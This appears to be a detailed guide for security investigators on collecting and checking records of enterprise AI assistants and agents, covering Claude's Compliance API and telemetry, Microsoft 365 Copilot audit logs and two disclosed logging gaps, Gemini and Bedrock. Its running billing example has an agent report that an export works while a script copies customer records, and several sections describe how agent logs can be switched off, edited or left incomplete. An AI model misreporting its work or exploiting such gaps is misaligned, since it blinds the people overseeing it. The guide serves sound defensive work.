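Each run of a scheduled task is a separate session, without the task's name or schedule, and the API has no list of existing tasks. The person named as having started a run may have set up the task weeks earlier and been on holiday when it ran. A session at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is therefore weak evidence that anyone was working then. To find out the schedule, the analyst would probably need to ask the employee or look in Cowork.

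### How to collect a session's last call

A collector can miss the end of a session without producing an error. For example, a collector might run every hour and request local sessions that have been active since its previous run. An agent makes its last call to the model at 9:59, but Anthropic needs a few minutes to make that call searchable, so the 10:00 run misses it. The 11:00 run requests only sessions active since 10:00, which excludes this one because its last activity was at 9:59. Later runs miss the call for the same reason.

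If the session consisted of one call, the company never learns that it happened. For a longer session, the company may have a transcript that stops just before the end. In the billing example, the last call contains the script's output and Claude's claim that the export works.

Anthropic recommends starting each search a few minutes before the previous run began. At 11:00, the collector would request sessions active since, say, 9:50. It would then download those transcripts again and discard duplicates using the session and message identifiers. Rechecking an older period, perhaps every night, would catch calls that took unusually long to appear.

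Collectors should not search local sessions by creation date alone. If an employee starts a session on Monday and returns to it on Thursday, a search on Thursday for new sessions will miss it, and the company's copy will still end on Monday. Remote sessions take more work because Anthropic offers no search by last activity for them. The collector has to list older sessions again, compare each session's time of last activity with the stored time, and download any that have changed.

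Long transcripts arrive in pages. A page can be shorter than requested even when more follow, so the collector must continue until Anthropic stops supplying a link to the next page. All of an organisation's security products share a limit of 600 requests a minute, which allows at most 36,000 transcripts an hour at one request each. A large company could reach this limit if several products each download everything. The repeated downloads that make collection safer also count towards it.

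### Passwords in the transcripts, and who can read them

The database password in the billing example would reach the company's SIEM in plain text. Anthropic returns messages as the software sent them, apart from the omissions and size limits, and doesn't mask credentials, web addresses or personal data. People sometimes paste passwords into chats, but agents are a bigger problem because they may collect passwords while reading configuration files without anyone noticing.

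A SIEM is often open to many more people than a customer database, so forwarding every transcript could expose secrets to people who shouldn't see them. Some data-routing products can mask text before it reaches the SIEM, and Cribl's catalogue entry describes masking for its Claude integration. A sensible arrangement is to send masked copies to the SIEM and keep the originals in a store that only a few investigators can open. If a live password appears in a transcript, the company should change it, since masking one copy doesn't remove it from the others.

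The August change also widened the access of some existing keys, because the permission that lets a security product read chats also lets it read sessions. Anthropic presented this as a convenience, since customers needed no new key. From August, a supplier that received a key in May to scan chats could therefore retrieve transcripts of agents working on programmers' laptops, and no one at the customer had to approve the wider access. ChatGPT divides its log permissions more finely, by category. Claude customers should check which suppliers hold such keys and whether each one needs them.

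On 24 September, Anthropic stopped including file names, project document names and artifact titles in audit events, and removed them from older events too. This protects privacy, but an alert for uploads with "payroll" in the file name would have stopped working that day. To look up a name now, a security team needs a key that can also read user content.

### Inference hooks: denying a prompt before the model sees it

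Inference hooks let a customer's own server run a check before the model answers, so they can prevent some of what the Compliance API can only report afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* covered the beta's launch on 5 August 2026, and Anthropic ended the beta on 20 October. Before August, according to Anthropic, Claude Code was its only product with a built-in way to block requests, and that check ran on the employee's own machine.

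In the billing example, the company's server could have detected the password in the log file and denied the request that would have passed it to the model. If the company had turned on checks of tool calls, the server would also have received the command before the script ran. But the command would have shown only the script's name, which is also all the analyst sees later. Without the script's contents, the server would have had little basis for blocking it, unless the company blocks all unfamiliar scripts.

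A denial can also block the rest of the conversation. The software resends the earlier messages with each new request, so a server that examines all of them will find the same password and deny the next request too. In Claude Code, the employee has to rewind to before the text that caused the denial or start again. Some employees will probably find this annoying enough to try a personal account, where the company can't check requests and doesn't get a transcript.

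An investigator should find out how the hooks were set up before drawing conclusions from them. Anthropic records each denial as an audit event, but a company can run a hook without blocking anything, apply it to only a fraction of requests, or exempt certain roles. If an employee has no recorded denials, it could mean that the employee broke no rules or that the hook was not blocking their requests.

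The server can also act only as a recorder, approving every request and storing the conversation it receives. Anthropic suggests this as an alternative to polling. The server gets text extracted from attachments, whereas session transcripts omit PDFs. Anthropic also says the hooks cover Claude Code on the web, which would give the company a record of cloud sessions that the Compliance API doesn't return.

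But the server receives each of Claude's replies only when the employee sends the next prompt, so its copy of a session would normally lack the last reply. If the server fails and the company has chosen to let requests through, it would also miss anything sent while it was down. A later download from the Compliance API can fill those gaps for sessions that both methods cover.

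## Microsoft 365 Copilot: event records without the text, and two gaps found by outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic give an Enterprise customer's collector the text of conversations. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, the collector gets a record that a conversation took place, with message identifiers and a list of the files Copilot used. Microsoft stores the text separately, and an investigator needs other tools and permissions to read it.

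### What one record contains

If a company has auditing turned on, Microsoft's compliance suite, Purview, writes a CopilotInteraction record when an employee uses Copilot. This table combines the fields listed in Microsoft's guide to its AI audit logs (February 2026 copy) with those in the sample records of its undated *Copilot interaction events overview*.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
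| UserId, ClientIP, CreationTime | The employee's account, the network address and the time |
| AppHost, AppIdentity | The program in which the employee used Copilot, such as Word, and the exact Copilot product |
| AgentId, AgentName, AgentVersion | The custom agent involved, if any |
| ThreadId | An identifier for the conversation |
| Messages | An identifier for each prompt and response, and a flag for a suspected jailbreak |
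| Contexts | The document, chat or meeting the employee was in at the time |
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item Copilot accessed, with its name, address and sensitivity label, what Copilot did with it, whether that succeeded, any policy that blocked it, and a flag for suspected prompt injection |
| AISystemPlugin | Extensions, including web search |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and publisher |

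Suppose the employee in the contract example had asked Copilot about the renewal terms. The record could show that Copilot read the contract for this employee on Tuesday afternoon and that the company had labelled the file confidential, though the label appears as a code the analyst has to look up. It would not include the question. The Messages field has a place for the size of each message, but Microsoft doesn't currently use it, so the analyst can't tell a one-line question from twenty pages of pasted text.

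The contract may appear in a different field of the record depending on how the employee used Copilot. In one of Microsoft's samples, a user uses Copilot in Word with a document about elephants open. The record lists that document under Contexts and leaves AccessedResources empty. In the other sample, the user asks through Bing, and the file that Copilot read appears under AccessedResources. An analyst who searched only AccessedResources for the contract could therefore miss people who had it open in Word when they used Copilot.

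The opposite mistake is also possible. A file listed under AccessedResources may never have appeared on the employee's screen, because Copilot can open several files briefly while it looks for an answer. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opposing lawyers could use these records to demand every file Copilot accessed. For a security team, the entry is good evidence that Copilot accessed the contract but weaker evidence that the employee read it.

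The value "BingWebSearch" in the plugin field of the Bing sample also shows that Copilot searched the web. The record has neither the search query nor the pages Copilot found. In the same interaction, Copilot read a file with a sensitivity label. An investigator would want to know whether anything from the file went into the query, but couldn't tell from this record.

The two warning flags point to different suspects. One marks a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to bypass its restrictions, and Microsoft attaches it to the user's prompt. The other marks a prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read. Microsoft attaches this flag to the file or email, so the analyst knows which item to examine. An employee whose record has only the prompt injection flag may be the victim.

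Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating Copilot. It recommends checking first who used the system, when and through which service, then what Copilot accessed, and only then alerts such as these flags. As TechInformed reported, the playbook treats the jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack that needs confirmation. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users and automated workflows can produce the same pattern. Either check soon requires the conversation text, because an analyst can't judge a suspected jailbreak without reading the prompt.

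Finding everyone who reached the contract through Copilot takes more work than looking up one employee. Microsoft tells analysts to export the search results as a spreadsheet file and filter by accessed resource there. A company that already sends these records to its SIEM can presumably search them directly.

### From the record to the text

Microsoft's pages can mislead customers about where the text of prompts and responses is stored. An undated Microsoft guide to Purview and Copilot says prompts and responses "are captured in the unified audit log", which is Microsoft 365's central record of activity. The log records that they occurred, but according to TechInformed, the June playbook says audit logs do not store the full text.

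Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft left the text of conversations out of the log for privacy and security. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest it from a general log. The log also omits the bodies of emails. This design is reasonable and avoids the problem of passwords from Claude transcripts ending up in a SIEM. But the Copilot records still include the names and addresses of files, and a name like "Redundancies March" can itself reveal confidential information. Anthropic's audit events no longer include file names.

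Purview offers two main ways to read the text of prompts and responses. For a single event, the quicker way is to open it in activity explorer, which is part of Purview's data security posture management (DSPM) tools for finding sensitive data at risk. Analysts can read the text there only if they belong to the Content Explorer Content Viewer role group, so an analyst with access to the audit log may still see an event with no text.

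The other way is eDiscovery. Microsoft keeps a copy of each prompt and response in the employee's mailbox. An investigator creates a case, selects that mailbox, limits the search to the item type "Copilot activity", and exports the results. This type also includes other AI applications. The steps Microsoft describes don't use the ThreadId from the audit record, so the investigator would probably have to find the right conversation by its time. Splunk says the exports are very detailed but take several steps to set up.

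Programmers can also retrieve interactions through Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft documents a beta version of this retrieval feature and says it does not support beta interfaces in production systems.

*Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) gives two reasons for an event without text. Purview may never have received the text, or it may have the text but not show it to this analyst. Bertram recommends sending one harmless made-up prompt and then checking, in order, that auditing is on, that a collection policy keeps the content, and that the investigator has permission to read it. The last step is to check for gaps that Microsoft documents as normal. For example, activity explorer shows no prompts or responses for an employee without a mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

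Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) found that Microsoft had saved some responses in Base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters. Anyone can decode it in seconds, but activity explorer could not display those responses at the time. The site still found encoded responses in mailbox records in August 2025, so an investigator should decode them before searching raw records for a customer's name.

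Agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, are less certain to have readable text. Their audit events contain only an identifier for the transcript. In its undated list of Copilot Studio events, Microsoft says the DSPM tool "attempts" to retrieve the matching conversation. It also says that some channels through which people reach these agents are excluded from logging, and that users need a Microsoft 365 licence for their interactions to be recorded. A company can also set a retention period of zero days for the text, in which case the event points to a conversation nobody can read. (Retention rules for Copilot were changing in October 2026, when Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, described Microsoft separating them from those for Teams, its chat and meetings app.)

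*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that conversations with agents that don't require users to sign in create no CopilotInteraction record.

An investigator who has the full conversation may still compare Copilot's answer with the wrong version of a file. For example, if Copilot summarized a contract on Tuesday and a colleague edited it on Wednesday, the summary may look wrong. Purview can keep the version that Copilot referred to, but only if the company has already set up a policy for this.

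### Records of other companies' AI applications

Purview can also record the use of AI applications that Microsoft didn't make. It gives them separate record types, and the type affects the cost.

| Record type | Applications covered | Cost, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CopilotInteraction | Microsoft's own Copilots | Included in the standard audit service |
| ConnectedAIAppInteraction | Custom-built or third-party applications that the company has deployed and registered | Some are charged by use |
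| AIAppInteraction | Third-party applications that the company has not deployed | Charged by use |

AIAppInteraction records can cover employees' use of personal ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI's logs omit. Purview creates these records from DLP checks in the browser or on the network, so they don't depend on which account the employee used. On Windows computers enrolled in Purview, DLP rules can also warn employees who try to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser, or block the paste. None of this would cover an employee who photographs the screen and uploads the picture from a private phone.

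The charge depends on the number of records, and Purview doesn't create the paid ones until the company turns on pay-as-you-go billing. A search for ChatGPT use may therefore come back empty just because nobody enabled billing. Microsoft's guide doesn't specify which uses of registered applications cost extra, though it says the standard service includes applications built with Copilot Studio or Azure AI Studio, Microsoft's platform for developers. A customer with other registered applications can find out by running a small trial and checking the bill.

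A record of another company's application also may not include its text. Microsoft said in August 2025 that activity explorer could show prompts and responses from third-party applications if the right permissions and policies were in place. Bertram's check of the collection policy is especially relevant here.

### File access that the log left out

The AccessedResources list matters because it may be the only record that a file was accessed. When an employee opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, the log gets an ordinary file-access event, but when Copilot reads the file for the employee, the log gets only the CopilotInteraction record. If that record leaves out the file, the log doesn't show that anyone accessed it.

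Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, came across this fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product feature that relied on Copilot's audit records. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes read a file and passed on its contents while the record named no file. Further tests showed that a user could cause this deliberately. An employee preparing to leave for a competitor could have used it to collect documents unnoticed, although Copilot would still have opened only files that the employee had permission to see.

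Korman reported the fault to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although MSRC was still officially trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. heise's *AI assistant*, a German press report on the case, describes the July change as an apparent silent fix. For customers deciding which records to distrust, 17 August is a safer cutoff than 10 July.

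The fault was at least a year old by then. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Korman learned of the talk only after he had reported the fault himself. Neither account includes an explanation from Microsoft of why the earlier disclosure didn't lead to a fix.

Korman and Microsoft then disagreed about whether Microsoft should tell customers. Korman asked for a CVE number, which would list the fault in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft first replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that it would apply this fix automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not Microsoft's published policy. According to heise, Microsoft had promised the year before to issue CVE numbers for critical faults in its cloud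 services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then said it had rated this fault "important", one level below "critical", and so would not issue a number. On 14 August, it told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem in any other way.

Korman concedes that the second reason is consistent with Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees with the policy. Microsoft's decision not to tell customers is harder to defend. The fix corrected new records but not old ones, so customers still needed to stop treating a missing file name in an older Copilot record as evidence that nobody had accessed the file. A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened patient files, or a company that had already closed an internal investigation, would want to know that.

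The number of wrong records is unknown. Korman tells organisations with Copilot licences that their logs are "probably wrong", because he found the fault by accident. His discovery shows that the fault could occur without any intent to hide something, but it is weak evidence of how often it did, since someone who spends the day asking Copilot about files and checking the log will see rare faults sooner than most people. Microsoft was much better placed to estimate the number, but neither account includes an estimate from the company.

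Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the fix within days, using the kind of request that had caused the fault, and the new audit record listed the files. The site also found that the mailbox copy of the interaction now listed the files Copilot had consulted, which investigators can compare with the audit record. This single published test supports Microsoft's claim that it fixed the reported fault, but it doesn't show that every file access is now recorded.

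### Administrative changes that the log left out

Datadog, a maker of monitoring and security software, found another gap the following month, in the records of changes to Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events that Copilot Studio records, so Datadog could compare that list with the events it received.

Datadog's researchers created a new agent and performed several of the listed actions on it. They changed its sign-in and logging settings, shared it with other users, and published it. After 30 minutes, the log in Purview contained only two types of event for this work: the creation of the agent and a general record of calls to Microsoft's servers. They waited 24 hours in case the rest were delayed, but nothing more appeared.

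Four types of event were missing:

- changes to how users sign in to an agent
- changes to its connection to Application Insights, a Microsoft monitoring service that can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version.

An investigator would want all of these. For example, a change to the sign-in settings can open an internal agent to outsiders, and a change to Application Insights can stop the agent's replies from being recorded.

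Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it by 15 September, rated it "important", and had a fix in place by 5 October. Datadog kept testing after that, with these results:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Datadog confirms that all four types of event now appear |
| 13 November 2025 | Datadog reports that two of them are missing again |
| 16 December 2025 | Microsoft says another fix is in development |
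| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds one of the two appearing some of the time |
| 2 March 2026 | Microsoft says its engineers can't reproduce the problem |

The two unreliable events were the changes to sign-in and to Application Insights. When Datadog repeated its original steps in March 2026, these events still appeared only occasionally or not at all. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft decided that it was working as intended and changed the documentation instead.

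Microsoft couldn't reproduce the later problem, but the fault might affect only some customers' systems or depend on timing. Datadog doesn't say how many attempts it made or in how many customer environments, so "occasionally" is hard to interpret. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells alerts based on these events. But Microsoft had confirmed the original gap and was preparing a further fix in December, so Datadog's account of the relapse seems at least partly credible.

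Datadog recommends alerts for both of the unreliable events, but that part of its article says they log correctly, which conflicts with its own retests. The alerts are still useful because one going off probably means somebody changed the setting, but a lack of alerts doesn't show that nobody did. For the period when events were missing, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and other activity there, which can identify who was working on agents but not what they changed.

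An alert can also miss an event by searching for the wrong name. Microsoft's list calls the logging change "BotAppInsightsUpdate", while Datadog searches for "BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate". A rule should accept both names, because an exact match on one would miss the other.

### How a customer can test a log

Korman and Datadog found these faults without access to Microsoft's systems. Each performed an action that should have left a record and then looked for the record. Any customer's security team can do the same with a test account and a harmless file, without knowing how the logging works.

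For Copilot, the test-message check suggested for ChatGPT should also involve a document. The tester asks Copilot about a file with an unusual name and, a day later, checks that the record exists and includes the file's name. Checking for the name matters because Korman's records existed, so a test that only counted records would have passed. The tester should then try to read the prompt through activity explorer and eDiscovery from the account an investigator would use, because an administrator with every permission may see text that the investigator can't.

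One successful test proves little when a fault is intermittent. If an event fails to appear half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of catching at least one failure. If it fails one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the fault 90% of the time, and it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which can be wrong. In Korman's case, the fault depended on what the user asked, so repeating one ordinary request 29 times might never have triggered it. Varying the wording, the application and the type of file is better than repeating the same request.

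For agents, the vendor's list of events makes a good checklist. The tester should use an agent built for testing and start with the changes that would do the most damage if missed, such as those to sign-in and logging. Datadog's results are a reason to repeat the test on a schedule, since all four events passed in October but two failed in November. A company could run the actions automatically every week and raise an alert if the expected record does not arrive within 24 hours.

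A vendor needs details to make use of a failed test. Microsoft asked Datadog for more testing data twice, in December and January, and still couldn't reproduce the fault. The tester should keep a note of the account, the exact time, the steps and the search that found nothing. These notes also help the company later, because they show the date from which its own investigators should stop relying on a particular record.

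### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google also separates event records from conversation text for Gemini, the AI assistant in its Workspace office software. According to Google in 2025, Gemini's audit events record who used it, when, in which application (such as Gmail or Docs) and for what kind of action, such as summarising, but not the prompt or the response. Administrators can search and export conversations from the separate Gemini app through Vault, Google's tool for eDiscovery and retention. Vault may not hold what an employee types to Gemini beside an open document. A company can check by sending a different distinctive phrase from the Gemini app, Gmail and Docs, then searching for each one in Vault.

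## Agents a company builds or hosts itself: telemetry the company must switch on

A company that builds its own agent on a model API may have no vendor transcript to retrieve. Anthropic's Compliance API gives Claude Platform customers audit events but no prompts or responses, according to the November 2026 copy of Anthropic's integrations catalogue. The events include new members, new access keys and file downloads. If a retailer's customer-service agent on that platform promised a refund, the feed might show who created the agent's access key, but not the promise.

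Agents that Anthropic hosts are an exception. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング* ("Session tracing", April 2026 copy) describes a timeline of each Claude Managed Agents session, including tool calls and their results. Developers and administrators can view the timeline, and programs can fetch it. Companies that run agents on their own servers usually use telemetry instead. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can export telemetry to any OpenTelemetry collector once the company configures the export.

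### One request as a trace

A customer asks the retailer's agent where order 4417 is. The model replies with a request to look up the order, the agent's software queries the order database, and a second call to the model turns the result into an answer. OpenTelemetry represents all this as one trace, a group of spans that share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and, except for the outermost one, its parent's. An invented trace for this request might look like this:

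| Span | Parent | Start | End | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent order-helper | None | 0.0 s | 4.6 s | The agent handled the request |
| chat claude-sonnet-5 | invoke_agent | 0.1 s | 1.7 s | The model asked for the lookup |
| execute_tool look_up_order | invoke_agent | 1.7 s | 2.4 s | The software queried the database |
| chat claude-sonnet-5 | invoke_agent | 2.4 s | 4.5 s | The model wrote the answer |

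An analyst can tell without any conversation text that the lookup came before the answer, took 0.7 seconds, and was the only tool call in the trace. If the agent had told the customer it had issued a refund, the lack of a refund call in the trace would be fairly good evidence that it hadn't. But this works only if the developers set up tracing for every tool, because a tool without tracing leaves no span.

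The trace can continue into other systems if the agent's software passes the identifier to them. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, when tracing is on, Claude Code passes the identifier to each shell command it runs and, if connected directly to Anthropic, also sends it by default to external tool servers it contacts over HTTP. This is close to the job label that Mishra and Sharad want. The receiving program still has to record the identifier, which malware presumably won't do.

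### Field names that can still change

In OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, every field name starts with "gen_ai". This table combines fields from the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, the database maker Greptime (2026), and *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on a forum run by the software company Vercel.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The type of operation, such as creating an agent |
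| gen_ai.agent.name | The agent's name |
| gen_ai.provider.name | The model's supplier |
| gen_ai.request.model, gen_ai.response.model | The model requested and the model that answered |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | The amount of text in and out |
| gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | The prompts and responses, if the company turns on content capture |
| gen_ai.tool.definitions | The descriptions of the tools available to the model |

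The last field could expose a malicious tool description, which Claude Enterprise transcripts omit.

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* both had the status "Development". The vendor TrueFoundry reported the same status in August. OpenObserve calls the chat fields "mature", which may fairly describe how widely people use them but isn't their official status.

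One company's agents can therefore use different names for the same information. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of tools that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier not to change the names they send by default, so customers have to opt in to the newer ones. According to the forum post, Vercel's AI toolkit stored prompts under a nonstandard name, "ai.prompt.messages". Claude Code doesn't use the standard token fields either, and its input count excludes text read from a cache, which the standard count includes. A SIEM rule that checks only one prompt field for passwords would miss those sent to agents that use a different field, and it wouldn't raise an error. Sending a test prompt through each agent is the easiest way to find out which field it uses.

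### Claude Code: which settings add the text

Claude Code sends nothing to a company's collector until someone turns on telemetry. With the default content settings, its events then include the user's account, the session, the model, token counts, an estimated cost, and how long each tool call took, whether it succeeded and whether it was approved. They also include the size of each prompt, response, tool input and tool result. A security team can use these sizes to find activity it should investigate, such as a database lookup that returned 30 MB when it usually returns 2 KB.

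The company can add text with these settings, as Anthropic described them in November 2026:

| Setting | What it adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS | Prompts, plus Claude's responses unless the company turns those off separately | Responses cut at 60 KB |
| OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES | Claude's responses | Cut at 60 KB |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS | Commands, file locations, tool names and other tool inputs | Commands in full; most other inputs cut at 512 characters |
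| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT | File contents and command output | Cut at 60 KB; requires tracing; omits failed calls, images and PDFs |
| OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES | Complete requests and responses, including the system prompt and tool descriptions | Cut at 60 KB in events, or complete in files on disk; no reasoning text |

The fourth setting adds tool content only to trace spans, so a company that exports events but not traces would receive no command output even with the setting on.

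In the earlier billing example, tool details would show the security team where the log file was and which command ran the script. Tool content would add the text of the log file, including the database password. Neither would show the script copying customer records.

The setting for raw requests fills most of the gaps in Claude Enterprise transcripts, but it uses a lot of storage because each request repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds 5 KB, a 40-step session contains 200 KB of conversation, but its requests total about 4,100 KB. Each request from the thirteenth step on would exceed the 60 KB limit, so a company that wants complete requests has to choose the file option and collect the files from the employee's computer.

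Administrators can fix the collector's address in managed settings, which override employees' own. But a developer can still turn off a type of telemetry unless the administrator also fixes the setting that selects where it goes, such as OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER for events. Anthropic prevents a code project's settings file from turning telemetry on, redirecting it or capturing text, but the file can turn events off if nobody has fixed that setting elsewhere. If an employee opens a malicious project downloaded from the internet, investigators could be left without an event record of that session.

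### Cowork: a setting on every computer

An administrator enters Cowork's collector address once for the whole organisation, but this doesn't configure Claude Code. A device policy on each employee's computer, called otlpContentCapture, controls which conversation text Cowork sends. Anthropic's Cowork reference (November 2026 copy) lists separate categories for prompts, responses and tool inputs. If the policy isn't set, current versions of the desktop app send no text, but some older versions send all three. A company that wants no text sent has to set the policy to an empty list, written as []. The app treats an empty string as an unset policy.

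Runlayer, which sells a product that collects Cowork's events, warns that sessions run before the change stay redacted because their text never reached the collector. No setting makes some sessions send their text. As of November, according to Anthropic, Cowork sent only metadata for sessions started on the web or a phone and for scheduled tasks in the cloud. An Enterprise customer can get the text of these sessions from the Compliance API, but a Team customer probably has no central copy.

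Anthropic's Microsoft 365 add-ins, by contrast, send content by default. Once a company configures a custom collector for them, they send the prompt, model calls, tool runs and file uploads, which Anthropic described in August 2026 as "complete audit telemetry". A company that uses one collector for both Cowork and the add-ins could receive only metadata from Cowork but the contents of a confidential spreadsheet from Excel. It should restrict access to the collector based on the sensitivity of the Excel data.

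### What telemetry adds to a vendor's transcript

Cowork's events always include the paths of the folders that the employee connected to the task. In the contract example, these paths could show that the agent had access to a folder of payroll records as well as the customer's file. The analyst could then check whether the agent opened anything in the payroll folder, which the paths alone don't show. The company can't turn these paths off in Cowork, so it has to mask sensitive folder names at the collector. Sensitive text in API error messages needs masking too, because these messages can repeat part of a request.

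Telemetry also includes token counts and an estimated cost, which Claude's transcripts lack. A session that costs fifty times the employee's usual amount may be a long but legitimate task, an agent stuck in a loop, or somebody else using the account. Because the cost is an estimate, it is better for finding unusual sessions than for checking a bill.

Claude Code's events describe the computer's operating system and processor type but don't name the computer. An installation identifier can probably distinguish an employee's laptop from their desktop, but it doesn't show which is which. The company has to add the computer's name on each machine as a custom attribute. If the value is set to "$(hostname)", Claude Code sends those literal characters instead of looking up the name. If any custom value contains a space, Claude Code drops all the custom values from events without an error. When Claude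 Code runs through Amazon Bedrock or with a direct API key, the events also don't include a Claude account, so the company has to add the employee's identity in the same way.

The value "user_permanent" in approval records has different meanings in the two products. In an interactive Claude Code session in a terminal, it means that the employee chose "Yes, and don't ask again" at that moment. Later calls under the saved rule get the value "config", which also covers several other kinds of automatic decision. In Cowork, later calls under the saved rule also get "user_permanent". An analyst who applied the Claude Code meaning to Cowork records could report that an employee had approved a file deletion at 15:12, when the employee had approved a general rule weeks before.

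### Session files on the employee's disk

Coding agents may also keep their own transcripts locally. Claude Code stores them as unencrypted text in .claude/projects, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* (June 2026 copy). These files exist even without telemetry, so they may be the only detailed record of a session that took place before the company started collecting telemetry.

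Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* (November 2026 copy), the manual for an open-source tool that reads these files, includes measurements from one developer's machine, which held about 3,000 files. The files contained prompts, Claude's text, and tool inputs and results, but usually not reasoning text. Some files from recent versions also contained the system prompt and tool descriptions. SkyWalking found these two additions in code editor sessions and in agents built on the Agent SDK, but hadn't confirmed them for the terminal program.

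The same measurements show how easily a collector could miss most of an agent's work. Claude Code can pass parts of a task to subagents, each with its own file, and many of those files are in deeper folders. Listing only the first folder of subagent files found 107 of 2,910. In addition, 330 of the 345 sessions in the developer's prompt history had no surviving transcript. These figures come from one machine and may not be typical, but a company that waits for an incident before collecting these files should expect many of them to be gone.

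A company can copy the files with a tool like SkyWalking's, which repeatedly checks for new text. For agents built on the Agent SDK, developers can have each batch of messages sent to the company's own storage as the session runs. Anthropic (October 2026 copy) says the agent writes to the local disk first and then forwards a copy. If the storage fails, the SDK tries at most three times, reports an error, drops the batch and lets the agent continue. The local file normally still has the missing messages. But if the agent resumed the session from the company's storage, the SDK deletes the local file at the end of the run, so a dropped batch is lost permanently.

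An investigator reading the stored copy can also miss earlier messages. The SDK's function for listing a session's messages returns what the agent would receive if it resumed, with earlier messages replaced by a summary. In Anthropic's example, a session has 503 stored entries but the function lists only 18 messages. An investigator should load the raw entries instead.

A file on an employee's computer is weaker evidence than a copy on a server. Anyone who controls the employee's account can edit or delete the file, and an agent that runs commands under that account may be able to as well. Anthropic can check Claude's words in a vendor transcript against its own records of what Claude generated, but a local file gets no such check. Immediately forwarding each batch to a server limits the problem because later edits to the file won't change the server's copy, provided that the employee's account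 can add to that copy but not alter it. Nightly copying leaves up to a day in which the file can be changed before it is copied.

Telemetry can sometimes expose an edited file, because each tool call has an identifier that appears in both the telemetry and the file. If the collector received a call that isn't in the file, somebody may have removed it. The comparison isn't proof, because Anthropic warns that the file format can change with any release. Both records also come from the same computer, so an attacker with full control of it could falsify both.

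### Amazon Bedrock's logs of model calls

A company that accesses models through a cloud platform can keep a server-side record there. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers, has a feature called model invocation logging, which was off by default in 2025. Customers could turn it on for each region and send the records to Amazon S3 (file storage), CloudWatch Logs (a searchable log service), or both.

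Each record could hold up to 100 KB of the request and 100 KB of the response. Bedrock put larger text and binary data in S3 as separate files, so a customer who used CloudWatch Logs also needed to set up an S3 location for them. Amazon may have changed these limits since, and a company should test them with a long document before relying on the logs.

An employee can't alter these records by editing a file on a laptop, though a cloud administrator with enough permissions could switch the logging off. The records identify the Amazon account role that made the call. If a department's agents share one role, the company needs its own telemetry or application logs to find out which employee was involved. Bedrock records only the model calls. It would log a model's request to delete a file, and the result if the agent sends it back, but not what actually happened on the disk.

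### Checking that a reported action took place

In the billing example, Claude reported in its last message that the export was working again. To check this, an analyst could start with the script's telemetry event, which records when the script finished and how long it ran. If it finished at 14:20:38 after 9 seconds, the analyst should search the other logs from about 14:20:29, allowing a few seconds for differences between clocks.

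| Question | Where to look | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the script run? | The laptop's process log | Claude Code started a program with the same command at that time |
| Did the export work? | The billing system's log | A new export arrived with the expected number of records |
| Which records did the script read? | The database's log | Queries from the script's database account |
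| Did data leave the company? | The network log | An upload from that laptop to an unfamiliar address |

The event's success field shows only that the tool finished without reporting an error. A badly written script can do that after exporting nothing, so the field isn't enough to answer the second question. The billing system's log is better evidence because it comes from the system that should have received the export, and it is stronger still if the agent had no permission to change it.

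The last two rows could reveal the theft, which is missing from the transcript and telemetry. If the laptop's security software records which program opened each connection, the analyst can trace the upload to the script and the script to Claude Code. Without that detail, the analyst knows only that the laptop connected to an unfamiliar address at a certain time, and another program the employee was running might have made the connection. The analyst should also search records from after the session ended, in case the script installed a scheduled job like the one in *AgentLoupe*.

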